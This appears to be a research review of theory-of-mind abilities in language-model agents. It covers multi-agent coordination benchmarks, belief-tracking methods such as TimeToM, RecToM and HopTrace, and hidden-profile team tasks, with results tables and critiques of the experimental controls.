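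In one failed task, agent 0 knows that a picture frame belongs in cabinet 43 in the kitchen, but it cannot enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows where the frame is but not where it should go. Each agent can send one message. Agent 0 should tell a teammate about the cabinet immediately, but it works on other things for 15 turns. Meanwhile, agent 1 guesses cabinet 40 and tells agent 2 to put the frame there. By the time agent 0 mentions cabinet 43, the frame is in the wrong place and the task is about to end.

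Juneja and colleagues ran every task three times and asked agents at the end of each run what their teammates knew. On the hard set, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three of its runs, while the same models averaged 45.0% on the questions about their teammates' knowledge.

These two figures are measured by different standards, because the 45.0% is an average over single runs. If models also had to answer the questions correctly in all three runs, the average would be about 16%. The table compares single runs throughout, giving the percentage of tasks completed and the score on the questions.

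| Model | Standard, completed | Standard, questions | Hard, completed | Hard, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

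On the standard set, there is no overall gap between knowing and doing, and both Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the questions. The gap appears only on the hard set. Juneja and colleagues produced that set by giving the task-writing program a larger share of examples that GPT-5.4 and two other models had failed, so the low completion rates partly result from the design. The design doesn't explain why scores on the questions more than doubled, and the questions in the hard set may simply be easier. For the last three models in the table, some runs are missing and count as failures. The percentages imply that each set's results cover 40 tasks, not all 150.

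Because the questions come at the end of a run, a correct answer does not show that the agent knew the same thing when it had to act. In the example, agent 0 might have failed early on because it had not thought about what its teammates knew, and realised only at turn 16 that they did not know about cabinet 43. It would still answer a later question about their knowledge correctly. To show that an agent ignored something it knew, an experimenter would have to question it when it makes the decision, perhaps in a copy of the run so that the question does not act as a hint.

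To control for practical skills, Juneja and colleagues gave every agent all the private information before accepting a task, and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51% of the generated tasks would have been impossible for the agents even with full information. Failures on the accepted tasks are therefore unlikely to come from trouble finding rooms or moving objects.

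The control does not separate theory of mind from communication, because agents who already know everything have little need to send messages. Agent 0 may have known that its teammates needed the cabinet number but given the message too low a priority. Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems such as withholding a fact, messaging the wrong teammate or asking someone to work in a room they could not enter. Some of these look like failures of theory of mind, but others could be poor planning.

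Another of their experiments gives some idea of how much planning matters. When the private information was allowed to include advice about whom to ask and what to pass on, the average completion rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Agents that follow this advice do not have to work out who needs to know what, or when to tell them. The agents still failed more than half the time, so deciding what to communicate was only part of the difficulty.

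The tasks are also a weak test of higher-order reasoning. Juneja and colleagues' deepest goals have the form K_a(K_b(K_c(φ))), meaning that agent a knows that b knows that c knows φ, which is second-order from a's point of view. But these goals only determine the questions at the end. A task counts as complete once the objects are in the right places and the right doors are open, whether or not anyone knows what anyone else knows. A team could therefore complete one of the deepest tasks without any second-order reasoning, or fail it for reasons unrelated to depth.

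## What does a separate theory-of-mind module add to one agent?

If an agent often fails to consider or keep track of what others know, its designer can assign that task to a separate module. Some modules only answer questions about beliefs. Others predict what another player will do, and the agent uses the prediction to choose an action. In both cases, the designer decides which steps to leave to the language model and which to fix in code or detailed instructions, so a higher score may reflect the designer's choices more than the model's ability.

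### Finding the moments that two characters share

*TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to number the events of a story and list the ones each character knows about. In the paper's example, John and Bob are in a room with some celery, which is in a basket at time 2, in a box at time 4 and on a table at time 7. John stays throughout, but Bob leaves at time 5. The method reduces the second-order question of where John thinks Bob will look for the celery to a first-order one, which is where Bob would look if he knew only about the events both men witnessed, from time 1 to time 5. The answer is the box.

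This method raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi's second-order questions from 65.5% to 94.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the shared times. GPT-4 answered 79% of the higher-order questions correctly when it had only the lists of what each character knew, and 96% when it also had the shared times. When it answered first and could then revise its answer after seeing the shared times, it scored 95%, so its first attempt added nothing.

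Shared times are not enough when one character secretly watches another. In the story of Murat's chocolate, Murat and Ayla both witness the moment when she moves it to the toy box, so this method would conclude that Ayla expects him to look there. But she doesn't know that he saw her, so she expects him to look in the drawer. The shared times are also the same whether the question asks what Ayla thinks Murat believes or what Murat thinks Ayla believes, although the answers can differ.

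RecToM, the method of Lei and colleagues, can handle this case because it builds Murat's version of the story inside Ayla's, where he never looked through the window. The language model translates each sentence into facts that become true or false, judges which of them a character could observe, and answers the question from the final list of facts. Ordinary code only keeps the list up to date.

Listing the facts after every event helped more than having code update the list. When Lei and colleagues had the model update the list itself, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. When they removed the lists of facts and kept only the events each character had observed, accuracy fell by 4 to 11 points.

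RecToM's instructions for Hi-ToM also include rules about who can observe what. For example, everyone notices when someone enters or leaves a room, but only the speaker and the listener know about a private remark. The model only has to apply these rules. It made more mistakes on stories and conversations where it had to judge for itself what people noticed. One story states that Leonardo does not notice a branch falling from a tree, but the model treated him as having seen it. In some FANToM conversations, it assumed that a person who had heard only the end of a discussion had heard all of it.

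### Writing records for a program to search

You and colleagues leave less to the model. Their method, HopTrace, uses one model call to turn a story into a list of records, and a program then answers every question about the story from that list. Each record contains the object's new location, who knows about the event, and whose own belief about the location changes. For the story of Murat's chocolate, the records would look like this:

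| Event | Location | Who knows about it | Whose own belief changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Murat puts the chocolate away in front of Ayla | drawer | Murat and Ayla together | Murat, Ayla |
| 2. Ayla moves it while Murat secretly watches | toy box | Murat → Ayla | Murat, Ayla |
| 3. Their mother moves it | TV stand | Mother | Mother |

"Together" means that each person knows about the event and knows that the other does. The arrow means that Murat knows what Ayla knows, but she doesn't know that he does. A record can also mark someone who the others wrongly believe saw the event.

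Suppose the question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The program searches the records once for each layer of belief, starting from the latest record each time:

1. For "Ayla thinks", it looks for the latest event that changed her own belief. This is event 2, so she thinks the chocolate is in the toy box.
2. For "Ayla thinks Murat thinks", it starts again from event 3. It rejects event 3 because neither child knows about it, and event 2 because the arrow points from Murat to Ayla. It stops at event 1, so the answer is the drawer.

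Only the last search affects the answer. The earlier ones make the result easier to check by showing which event settles each shorter part of the question, but the program would return "drawer" without them. HopTrace therefore looks for the latest record that fits the whole chain of names, rather than reasoning from one mind to the next. Its accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the model has filled in the "who knows about it" column correctly.

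You et al. compared HopTrace with step-by-step reasoning, TimeToM and RecToM on the 500 certified questions about HopToM's prose stories. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 90.3 | 62.0 | 49.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 | 55.2 |
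| TimeToM | 72.5 | 67.5 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 42.5 | 55.3 |
| RecToM | 74.5 | 64.8 | 49.0 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 54.9 |
| HopTrace | 91.8 | 67.0 | 72.8 | 70.3 | 81.0 | 76.6 |

TimeToM and RecToM did no better overall than step-by-step reasoning. They gained a few points on the deepest questions but lost more than 15 points on the first-order ones. HopTrace's advantage begins at third order, and it was no better than TimeToM at second order. HopTrace also used about 4,200 tokens per story to answer nine questions, while RecToM used about 165,000 to answer five.

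HopTrace still helps when models use extended thinking. In that setting, the four models averaged 83.2% on fourth-order questions and 85.8% on fifth-order ones with HopTrace, compared with about 60% when they answered directly.

To find out which parts of the method matter, You and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested all 900 questions about the prose stories, including the controls:

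- Without the arrows, so that each record had only a plain list of people who knew about the event, accuracy fell by 23.5 points.
- When the program stepped back in time through each person's own beliefs, instead of starting a fresh search for each layer, accuracy fell by 39.9 points.
- When the language model applied the search rules instead of the program, accuracy fell by 20.4 points.

The scores behind the last average varied widely by model. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 applied the rules nearly as well as the program did. Without the program, the records did not help the other two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 29.2%, compared with 36.2% when it answered the same questions directly, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 34.4%, compared with 34.2%.

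On the 90 questions about HopToM's ten original plots, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 100% when You and colleagues replaced the models' records with correct ones, so all the errors came from writing the records and none from the program's rules. However, the 100% shows little about how well the rules would work on other stories, because You and colleagues used the same kind of record to plan who knew what in each HopToM story and checked the answers against it. Other stories may involve doubt or half-trusted rumours, which these records cannot represent.

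### Why RecToM's score fell from 100% to 72%

Lei and colleagues report that RecToM answered every Hi-ToM question correctly with GPT-5.4 and with Qwen3.5. RecToM averaged 72.0% when You and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark. The two groups mostly used different models, but that cannot fully explain the gap, because both tested Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives that model's Hi-ToM scores in percent.

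| Method | Lei and colleagues | You and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 92.3 | 70.6 |
| TimeToM | 87.8 | 45.6 |
| RecToM | 98.5 | 67.5 |

Plain step-by-step reasoning also lost about 22 points, so something other than RecToM probably caused much of its 31-point drop. Errors in the benchmark may account for part of it. For 138 of Hi-ToM's 600 questions, the benchmark's two copies list different correct answers. If both copies are scored, a method that always answers them the same way could score at most 88.5%. HopTrace's best score on Hi-ToM, 87.6%, is just below this limit. Lei and colleagues used only 400 of the questions, which may have contained fewer contradictions.

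The models tested by You and colleagues may also have reasoned less, because the main runs did not request extended thinking, while Lei and colleagues ran Gemini at its default of high reasoning effort. Reasoning effort probably matters more for step-by-step reasoning than for RecToM, which still scored 97.3% when Lei and colleagues reduced Gemini's effort to low.

The most likely reason RecToM lost more than step-by-step reasoning did is the prompts. You and colleagues adapted the prompts of the rival methods, and RecToM depends heavily on precise rules about who can observe what. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it for tasks that specify such rules. HopToM's secret watchers, inattentive bystanders and honest mistakes don't fit the rules for Hi-ToM, and this mismatch may also explain RecToM's poor results on HopToM.

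Each group found its own method best, and each had more reason to improve its own prompts than its rivals'. An independent comparison using the same models, questions and thinking time would be more convincing than either result.

### One model's notes can help another

Writing down who knows what and answering questions about it are partly separate abilities. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one model convert a story into notes without seeing the question, then gave the story and the notes to a model that answered it. For each moment, the notes cover the state of the surroundings and what each person observes, thinks or feels, and does. In one story, Mia finds her daughter Isla playing video games the day after forbidding it. The notes include Mia's disappointment and her leaving the room.

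The notes improved accuracy in 30 of 35 combinations of model and test. On reworded ToMi stories, OpenAI's o1 scored 83.5% by itself and 94.3% with notes from o3-mini, a smaller model that was slightly worse than o1 at answering the questions. o1 improved more with o3-mini's notes than with its own. Notes written as a bulleted list worked as well as notes written as structured data.

A model also needs some ability to use the notes. When Zhou and colleagues gave notes from o3 to four Qwen models of different sizes, the two larger ones gained 13 to 14 points, while the two smaller ones gained only 1 or 2. HopTrace avoids this problem by having a program read the records.

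Zhou and colleagues examined 64 questions that o1 still got wrong with its own notes. Most of the errors, about 80%, began in the notes, as they did with HopTrace, and 8% began in the reasoning afterwards. In one case, Amelia had already left the garden when Evelyn moved a persimmon from a basket to a bucket, but the notes listed Amelia as having seen the move.

The average gain was largest on FANToM, at 11 points, and smallest on Hi-ToM, where the gain of about 2 points could easily be due to chance. The gain on Hi-ToM may be small because the notes list what each person observes, but not who knows that they observed it. HopTrace lost much of its accuracy without that information.

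### Testing guesses about another player

Answering questions about a story is easier than dealing with another player, whose strategy an agent has to discover during the game. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built an agent for this purpose with modules for perception, memory and planning, and a theory-of-mind module that forms hypotheses about the other players. In their version of rock, paper, scissors, two players walk around a map collecting resources that stand for the three moves, and then challenge each other. The module works as follows:

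1. GPT-4 reads the history of the game and proposes a hypothesis, such as "this player always chooses rock".
2. It predicts the opponent's next move separately from the new hypothesis and from up to five of the best earlier ones.
3. After the move, code raises the value of each hypothesis that predicted it correctly and lowers the others.
4. GPT-4 sees the best hypotheses so far and tries to improve on them.
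5. Once a hypothesis has a high enough value, the agent bases its plans on it and stops looking for new ones until its predictions fail.

The value V of a hypothesis changes according to a rule that psychologists developed for animal learning:

V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 after a correct prediction and −1 after a wrong one, and the agent relies on a hypothesis only if its value V is at least 0.7. If V starts at zero, four correct predictions in a row raise it to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76, which passes the threshold. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and three more correct ones bring it back above 0.7. The agent can therefore abandon a hypothesis quickly when an opponent changes strategy.

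Cross and colleagues also tested the same agent with an ordinary planner in place of the theory-of-mind module. The table gives the average reward over five episodes. Rewards are comparable only within each game.

| Game | Other player | With the module | Ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | always plays rock | 50.5 | 15.6 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | always plays scissors | 63.8 | 14.4 |
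| Rock, paper, scissors | plays whatever beats the agent's last move | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| Cooking together | skilled | 628.3 | 402.9 |
| Cooking together | unhelpful | 426.8 | 292.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | copies the agent's last move | 52.5 | 42.2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | always defects | 21.9 | 22.5 |

In rock, paper, scissors, the module helped most against opponents that require the least theory of mind, such as one that always plays rock. A program could predict that opponent just by counting its moves. The opponent that reacts to the agent's last move is a better test of theory of mind, because the agent has to consider how its choice will affect the next round. Against that opponent, the difference between the agents with and without the module was well within the margin of error.

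In this game, the module may help mainly by making the agent remember a good guess and act on it. Riemer and colleagues found that language models often predict an opponent's move correctly and then fail to play the winning response. Here, the code keeps the best hypothesis, and the instructions tell the model to plan around it. Consistent with this, keeping any earlier hypotheses at all gave the biggest improvement, and keeping more than three added little. Without the scoring, GPT-4 could find the right hypothesis, but not reliably.

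The cooking game is better evidence that the module helps an agent adapt to a partner. The agent's lead over the ordinary planner was larger with a skilled partner than with an unhelpful one, although other things also affected these scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained by reinforcement learning outscored the agent with the module against eight of the ten kinds of opponent. Cross and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's poor spatial reasoning, since their agent often crossed the map for resources it could have found nearby.

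How well the module works also depends on the language model, as GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with the same modules. Cross and colleagues had to write the game's rules into the prompts and design the steps by hand, and they list both as limitations. The module's hypotheses mostly concern other players' strategies, goals and skill, so the experiments don't show whether the agent could handle a player with a false belief about the map.

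### Imagining the reaction before speaking

Zhou and colleagues used their notes to choose actions in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated conversations in which two characters have private goals. The agent first drafts a remark. Another model predicts what would happen next, including how the other character might interpret the remark, and the agent then revises its draft. The method predicts only one step ahead, partly because errors would accumulate over several steps.

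In 100 difficult conversations, adding a predictor improved the agent's score for achieving its goal in most pairings of agent and predictor, but some pairings scored the same or worse. A model that was a better agent was not necessarily a better predictor. GPT-4.1 scored 6.04 out of 10 as an agent and Llama 4 scored 4.52, yet agents did about equally well with predictions from either.

These results don't show that the predictions about the other person caused the improvement, because the comparison was with agents that had no predictor. Drafting a remark, thinking about it and revising it could help even if the prediction were useless. A better control would give the agent a prediction from a different conversation and let it revise its draft in the same way.

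### When thinking about teammates does not help

A module can be as simple as an extra section in the agent's response. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested two such sections in a simulated city. Three agents supply food, medicine and security to three districts from a depot. Every district uses 10 units of each resource per turn and loses health when it runs short. Agents can carry only a limited amount and move only between neighbouring districts, so they have to coordinate.

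An agent writes down what it expects its teammates to do in a section called "Beliefs on Others", and its own view of the situation in another called "Internal Beliefs". A logic program checks the "Internal Beliefs" section for contradictions, and the agent gets up to three attempts to fix them. Kostka and Chudziak tested agents with both sections, only one (trying each), or neither, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which are now old models.

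The results were mixed. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in every version, so neither section could help it much. Llama did best with only the section about others and worse with both. According to Kostka and Chudziak, the stronger models sometimes predicted their teammates correctly and coordinated better, while the weaker ones often made false predictions that misled them. But the researchers also conclude that some of the weaker models benefited most, and report that GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both sections. They did not test whether the differences were statistically significant, so it remains unclear which models benefit.

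The design may explain why the effects were inconsistent. The agents take turns and announce their plans in a shared record, so they often have little left to infer about one another. The system also doesn't check predictions about a teammate against what the teammate then does, whereas the scoring in Hypothetical Minds would. The logic program can find contradictions in an agent's beliefs, but consistent beliefs can still be wrong. For example, an agent that wrongly expects the food supplier to visit a district could pass the check and plan around a delivery that never comes.

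### What the designer builds in and what the model supplies

HopTrace can answer a fifth-order question without the language model doing any fifth-order reasoning, but the model still needs theory of mind. To draw the arrow from Murat to Ayla, it has to recognise that Murat can see through the window and that Ayla doesn't know he is there. The model judges what one person knows about another's knowledge one event at a time, and the program extends these judgements to questions of any depth. Qwen3-32B often left these details out of its records, and HopTrace raised its accuracy on the whole of HopToM from 25.3% to only 38.7%, while Gemma 4 31B rose from 33.2% to 67.7%.

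The experiments also come close to the test for a built-in ability. In that test, success should disappear when a useless list replaces the real one and return when a different model gets the real list. HopTrace became much less accurate when its records no longer showed who knew about whose knowledge, though the rest of each record remained. o1 improved when it received notes from o3-mini. Both results suggest that the content of the written record matters, not just the extra text or computation.

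In the modules that guide action, the designer also decides whether the agent thinks about other minds at all. Wagner and colleagues treat making this decision as a separate skill, and o1-preview seemed to lack it in the persuasion game until it was given a menu that prompted it to ask questions. Hypothetical Minds is coded to always consider its opponents, so its success does not show that GPT-4 would have done so unprompted. The module also made a game of rock, paper, scissors more expensive, at about $10 compared with $4 for the ordinary planner, even when the opponent played rock every time.

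## Do teams of agents with roles develop higher-order reasoning?

A designer can put several agents with different roles in a team and hope that working together makes them reason about one another without a theory-of-mind module. An early paper, *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), reported "emergent collaborative behaviors and high-order Theory of Mind capabilities" in teams of three agents.

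### Three agents and five bombs

In the text game, agents called Alpha, Bravo and Charlie look for five bombs in five connected rooms. Each bomb has a sequence of one to three colours, and the team must use wire cutters of those colours in that order. Each agent has cutters in two of the three colours, so a bomb that needs all three requires at least two agents. On each turn, an agent can move to a neighbouring room, inspect a bomb or use a cutter, and can also send a message to both teammates. It sees only the room it is in, but knows where its teammates are. The team has 30 rounds and earns 10 points for each step of a sequence, up to 90.

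All three agents in a team ran on the same model, either GPT-4 or the weaker ChatGPT. They could remember only the rules and the previous two rounds. Li and colleagues therefore gave some GPT-4 teams a "belief state", a text in which each agent recorded facts such as where each bomb was and what colours it needed.

During the game, the researchers asked agents three kinds of questions about facts such as what was in Room 5: whether the agent itself knew the fact, whether a teammate knew it (first-order), and whether a teammate knew that the agent knew it (second-order). The last three columns of the table give the percentage of correct answers.

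| Team | Score | Rounds | Own knowledge | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 43 | 30.0 | 79.0 | 41.9 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 with belief state | 90 | 12.3 | 97.2 | 80.1 | 69.4 |
| Agents trained on the game | 90 | 11.0 | – | – | – |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | – | – | – |

Both GPT-4 teams got the maximum score, and the one with the belief state was almost as fast as agents that had trained on the game for 45 million steps. The central planner was faster still, but it had perfect information and controlled all three agents. ChatGPT's team did little better than agents acting at random, which scored 38.

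In the GPT-4 teams with a belief state, Alpha took charge and gave the others tasks, although nobody had told it to lead. Li and colleagues also saw agents help one another and resolve conflicts. They made these observations by reading the transcripts. The name "Alpha" already suggests a leader, so this result is less surprising than if Charlie had taken charge.

### When a teammate is wrong

The agents had most trouble with second-order questions after one of them had spread false information, usually by announcing a move that the rules did not allow. In one game, Alpha told the team it was going to Room 8, which it could not reach. The researchers then asked Alpha whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8.

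The question falsely assumes that Alpha reached the room. A good answer would point this out and add that Charlie might have believed the message but could also see where Alpha was and work out that the move had failed. Alpha answered only that Charlie might assume it would eventually learn what was in the room. In their reference answer, the researchers confuse Room 8 with Room 5 at one point, so these questions are hard for people too.

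False information is still a problem for newer models. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided the facts about a patient or a disaster among several agents, gave one agent misleading evidence, and added misleading facts to the information they all shared. On average, teams answered the main question correctly 64.7% of the time but identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time.

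Teams could often answer correctly because the question did not depend on the false facts, so a team can do its task well without its members knowing which of them is wrong. But when models later wrote broader treatment plans from shared information that still contained false facts, 43% of the plans conflicted with those based on correct information.

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) compares kinds of bad message in teams where "directors" with separate information guide a "builder". It reports that false statements did the most damage, followed by irrelevant ones, then those with too much or too little information, and finally unclear ones.

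### Did the bomb team add anything?

Li and colleagues used "high-order" to mean second-order. Plain GPT-4 did slightly better on the second-order questions than on the first-order ones, so the extra layer does not seem to have made the questions harder.

One reason may be that every message went to the whole team. In one case, Alpha correctly said that Charlie knew that Alpha knew what was in Room 5, because Alpha had announced that it was going there. That one message establishes both layers of knowledge, so the question is effectively first-order. The instructions also stated that teammates would not know about an action or its consequences unless someone told them. An agent could therefore answer many questions of either order by checking what it had said.

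The percentages are also hard to interpret. ChatGPT's 11.6% is far below the 50% expected from guessing yes or no. It may have leaned towards the wrong answer, or the people judging the answers may also have required a correct explanation. Each condition had only three trials. The three with the belief state contained about 110 actions in total, so even if the researchers asked a second-order question after every action, the five-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

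Most of the ability probably came from the model. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had the same game, roles and messages, but their second-order scores differed by more than 50 points. The researchers supplied the belief state, which raised first-order accuracy by 20 points, perhaps because it tracked teammates' locations and past events, although it did not record what teammates knew.

Li and colleagues did not ask the same questions outside a team, so their results don't show whether the team contributed anything. Copying Alpha's prompt into another copy of GPT-4 would not work as a control. The model does not learn during the game, so Alpha is just GPT-4 and the text in its prompt, and the copy would give practically the same answers.

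A useful control has to change the text given to GPT-4, for example by replacing the team's conversation with a narrator's plain account of who went where, what they saw and what they told one another. If GPT-4 answered second-order questions equally well from this account, the team would have contributed only the events that the questions were about. If it did worse, something in the conversation must have helped, such as one agent reminding another of what a third had missed. The experimenter could then remove those reminders and see whether accuracy fell.

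Testing whether teamwork improves task performance requires a different control, in which one copy of GPT-4 receives everything the three agents see and directs all of them. The central planner had this information, but it was a search program, so its speed is little evidence of what GPT-4 could have done alone.

### What roles do for a team

Alpha, Bravo and Charlie differed only in their names, starting positions and tools. Other systems assign much more detailed roles. MetaGPT, one of several described by van Duijn and colleagues, imitates a software company. A product manager lists the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, engineers write the code and a tester checks it. ChatDev divides similar work into short conversations between an instructor and an assistant, and makes agents ask for missing details before they respond. In CAMEL, two agents with complementary roles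 break down a problem in conversation. AutoGen lets developers define the agents' roles and patterns of conversation.

Assigned roles and shared documents can make theory of mind less necessary. MetaGPT's engineer does not have to guess what the architect intends, because the architect has written it down in an agreed format. The tester does not have to infer that someone should look for mistakes, because that is its assigned role. If such a team writes better software than a single agent, the improvement may come from the division of work, the written documents or the extra checking, rather than from agents reasoning about each other's minds.

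Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a team of agents outperforming a single query to a model is not enough to establish collective intelligence. They also describe an experiment based on the Stanford prison study, in which agents played guards and prisoners and some became abusive. Roles can therefore change how a model behaves without giving it any new ability.

### When each member knows something different

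A better test of a team's social reasoning gives each member information that the others lack. In one such task, which psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the group can find the right one only by combining what its members know separately. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985. *Consilience* (2026) recounts that people find it difficult because they tend to discuss what they all already know.

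Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, made 65 tasks of this kind for language models. In one, four agents have to choose between West City, which they can reach by a bridge, East Town, which lies beyond a tunnel, and North Hill. Seven shared facts make the city and the town look attractive. Each agent also knows one further fact:

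- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream will release water in a minute.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the team should choose North Hill, but no single agent knows enough to work this out.

Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1% of the time after a discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the team's facts. This comparison is close to the second control that the bomb experiment lacked. The best team, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1%, while the same model alone with all the facts scored 98.1%.

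People also struggled with three of these tasks, but discussion helped them more. Their accuracy was 12.5% before discussion, 38.5% afterwards and 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 0.8%, 23.3% and 73.3%. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the first and last figures for people, and about a third of it for GPT-4.1.

To find out where the teams failed, Li, Naito and Shirado changed how the agents communicated in 18 of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

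| Communication | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises every round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Agents exchange facts and objections, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Agents disclose everything in their first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The models could combine the facts once they had them, so the main problem was that agents did not share what they knew. Li, Naito and Shirado conclude that the agents failed to reason about what others might know but had not said. They may be right, but the instructions did not tell agents that their information differed, and someone in a meeting could reasonably assume that everyone has had the same briefing. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed, accuracy on the three tasks rose from 23.3% to only 36.7%. An instruction to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

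An experimenter could learn more by asking an agent, before it speaks, whether the others know about the dam. If it says they do, it is wrong about what they know. If it says they don't and still keeps quiet, it has literal theory of mind but fails to act on it. Success on these tasks is less informative, since a team whose members list every fact they know can solve them without considering one another's knowledge.

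Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in teams of three but by less than one point in teams of seven, although the larger teams had different tasks. Assigning one of four agents the role of dissenter raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Some agents may also disagree with the group without saying so. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) describes a check for this in which each agent makes a public recommendation and a separate call to the model records its private answer, which the other agents never see.

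### Asking the right colleague

Teams also lose information in tasks more realistic than hidden profiles. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built the problems in *TeamGym* from contracts, company filings, medical papers and computer code. For each problem, they identified a small set of facts that were all necessary for the right decision. In one tax problem, for instance, a participant knows that someone called George received a payment of $5,012.

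Across eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all. It fell by another 19.9 points when the members had to find their facts in documents. Poor theory of mind cannot explain the whole loss, because a team member can also overlook a fact or describe it badly.

In these teams, a coordinator chose who would speak and asked each participant a question. On the finance problems, this worked worse than letting everyone speak in turn, especially when one participant held all but one of the facts. The coordinator did not know how much that participant knew, so it often asked about only some of those facts, and the participant answered without mentioning the rest. When Park and colleagues replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute", this extra disadvantage disappeared.

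Messages with no useful information caused a different problem. In some tax problems, members received documents containing none of the necessary facts but still sent messages about them. The team made the right decision only 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted those messages and left the rest of the discussion unchanged, the figure rose to 68.9%.

Park and colleagues also trained a coordinator and its participants together, rewarding them only for good final decisions. The coordinator learned to question every participant in all the contract problems, up from 81% of them, and the average score rose from 12% to 22%. It kept doing this on problems about company mergers, but the score there barely changed. Questioning everyone makes sense for a coordinator that cannot tell who knows what, and it requires very little theory of mind.

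In many workplaces, agents also have to keep secrets. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the simulated conversations of SOTOPIA to teams of three to five agents. In one of its 160 scenarios, a manager, a human-resources officer and a finance officer plan redundancies. The human-resources officer knows that one employee is on protected leave but must not reveal it. Agents can speak to the whole group or send private messages, and each has a list of the subjects each role is likely to know about.

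The overall score combines sharing the right facts, asking for missing ones, doing so quickly and protecting secrets. GPT-5 achieved the best result, 0.62 out of 1, with a second model call that analysed what the others knew and wanted. Asking for missing facts was the weakest skill in almost every case. When an agent failed at this, it had asked no one 79.8% of the time and the wrong person only 10.3% of the time. Most agents exchanged information in the first four rounds, then repeated themselves for the rest of the conversation.

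YS and colleagues had some agents keep notes on what each teammate knew, wanted and thought of them. As a control, other agents kept notes of the same length and structure about their own plans. Most studies of theory-of-mind prompts, including Kostka and Chudziak's, lack such a control. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Measure | No notes | Notes on own plans | Notes on teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
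| Sharing the right facts | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Asking for missing facts | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Speed | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Serious privacy violations (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Overall | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

More than two thirds of the overall gain came from keeping structured notes of any kind. Notes about teammates helped further with sharing and secrecy, where an agent has to consider what the others already know. For asking questions, they were worse than notes about the agent's own plans, perhaps because an agent has to notice what it lacks before it can ask. YS and colleagues ran this control on only one old model. GPT-5 gained much less from notes about teammates than GPT-4o did.

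The researchers designed these notes as a module, so the improvement comes from an ability built into each agent. The scenarios also do not test how many layers of belief an agent can handle. An agent that records what a teammate thinks about it may be using second-order reasoning, but its score depends on what it shares, asks and conceals.

### From teams to towns

Larger societies of agents have produced more striking behaviour, but even less direct evidence about nested belief. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes 25 agents living for two game days in a simulated town called Smallville. Each had a memory of past events, made plans and drew general conclusions from its experiences. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. By the end, 13 agents including her knew about the party, and five of the 12 she had hoped would come attended.

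Nobody planned how news of the party would spread, but passing on an invitation does not require much theory of mind. The researchers asked agents whether they knew about the party, but not what they thought their neighbours knew. Of the seven who stayed away, three had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had not planned to go. Another agent, Tom, remembered that he was supposed to discuss an election with Isabella at the party, but was not sure there was a party.

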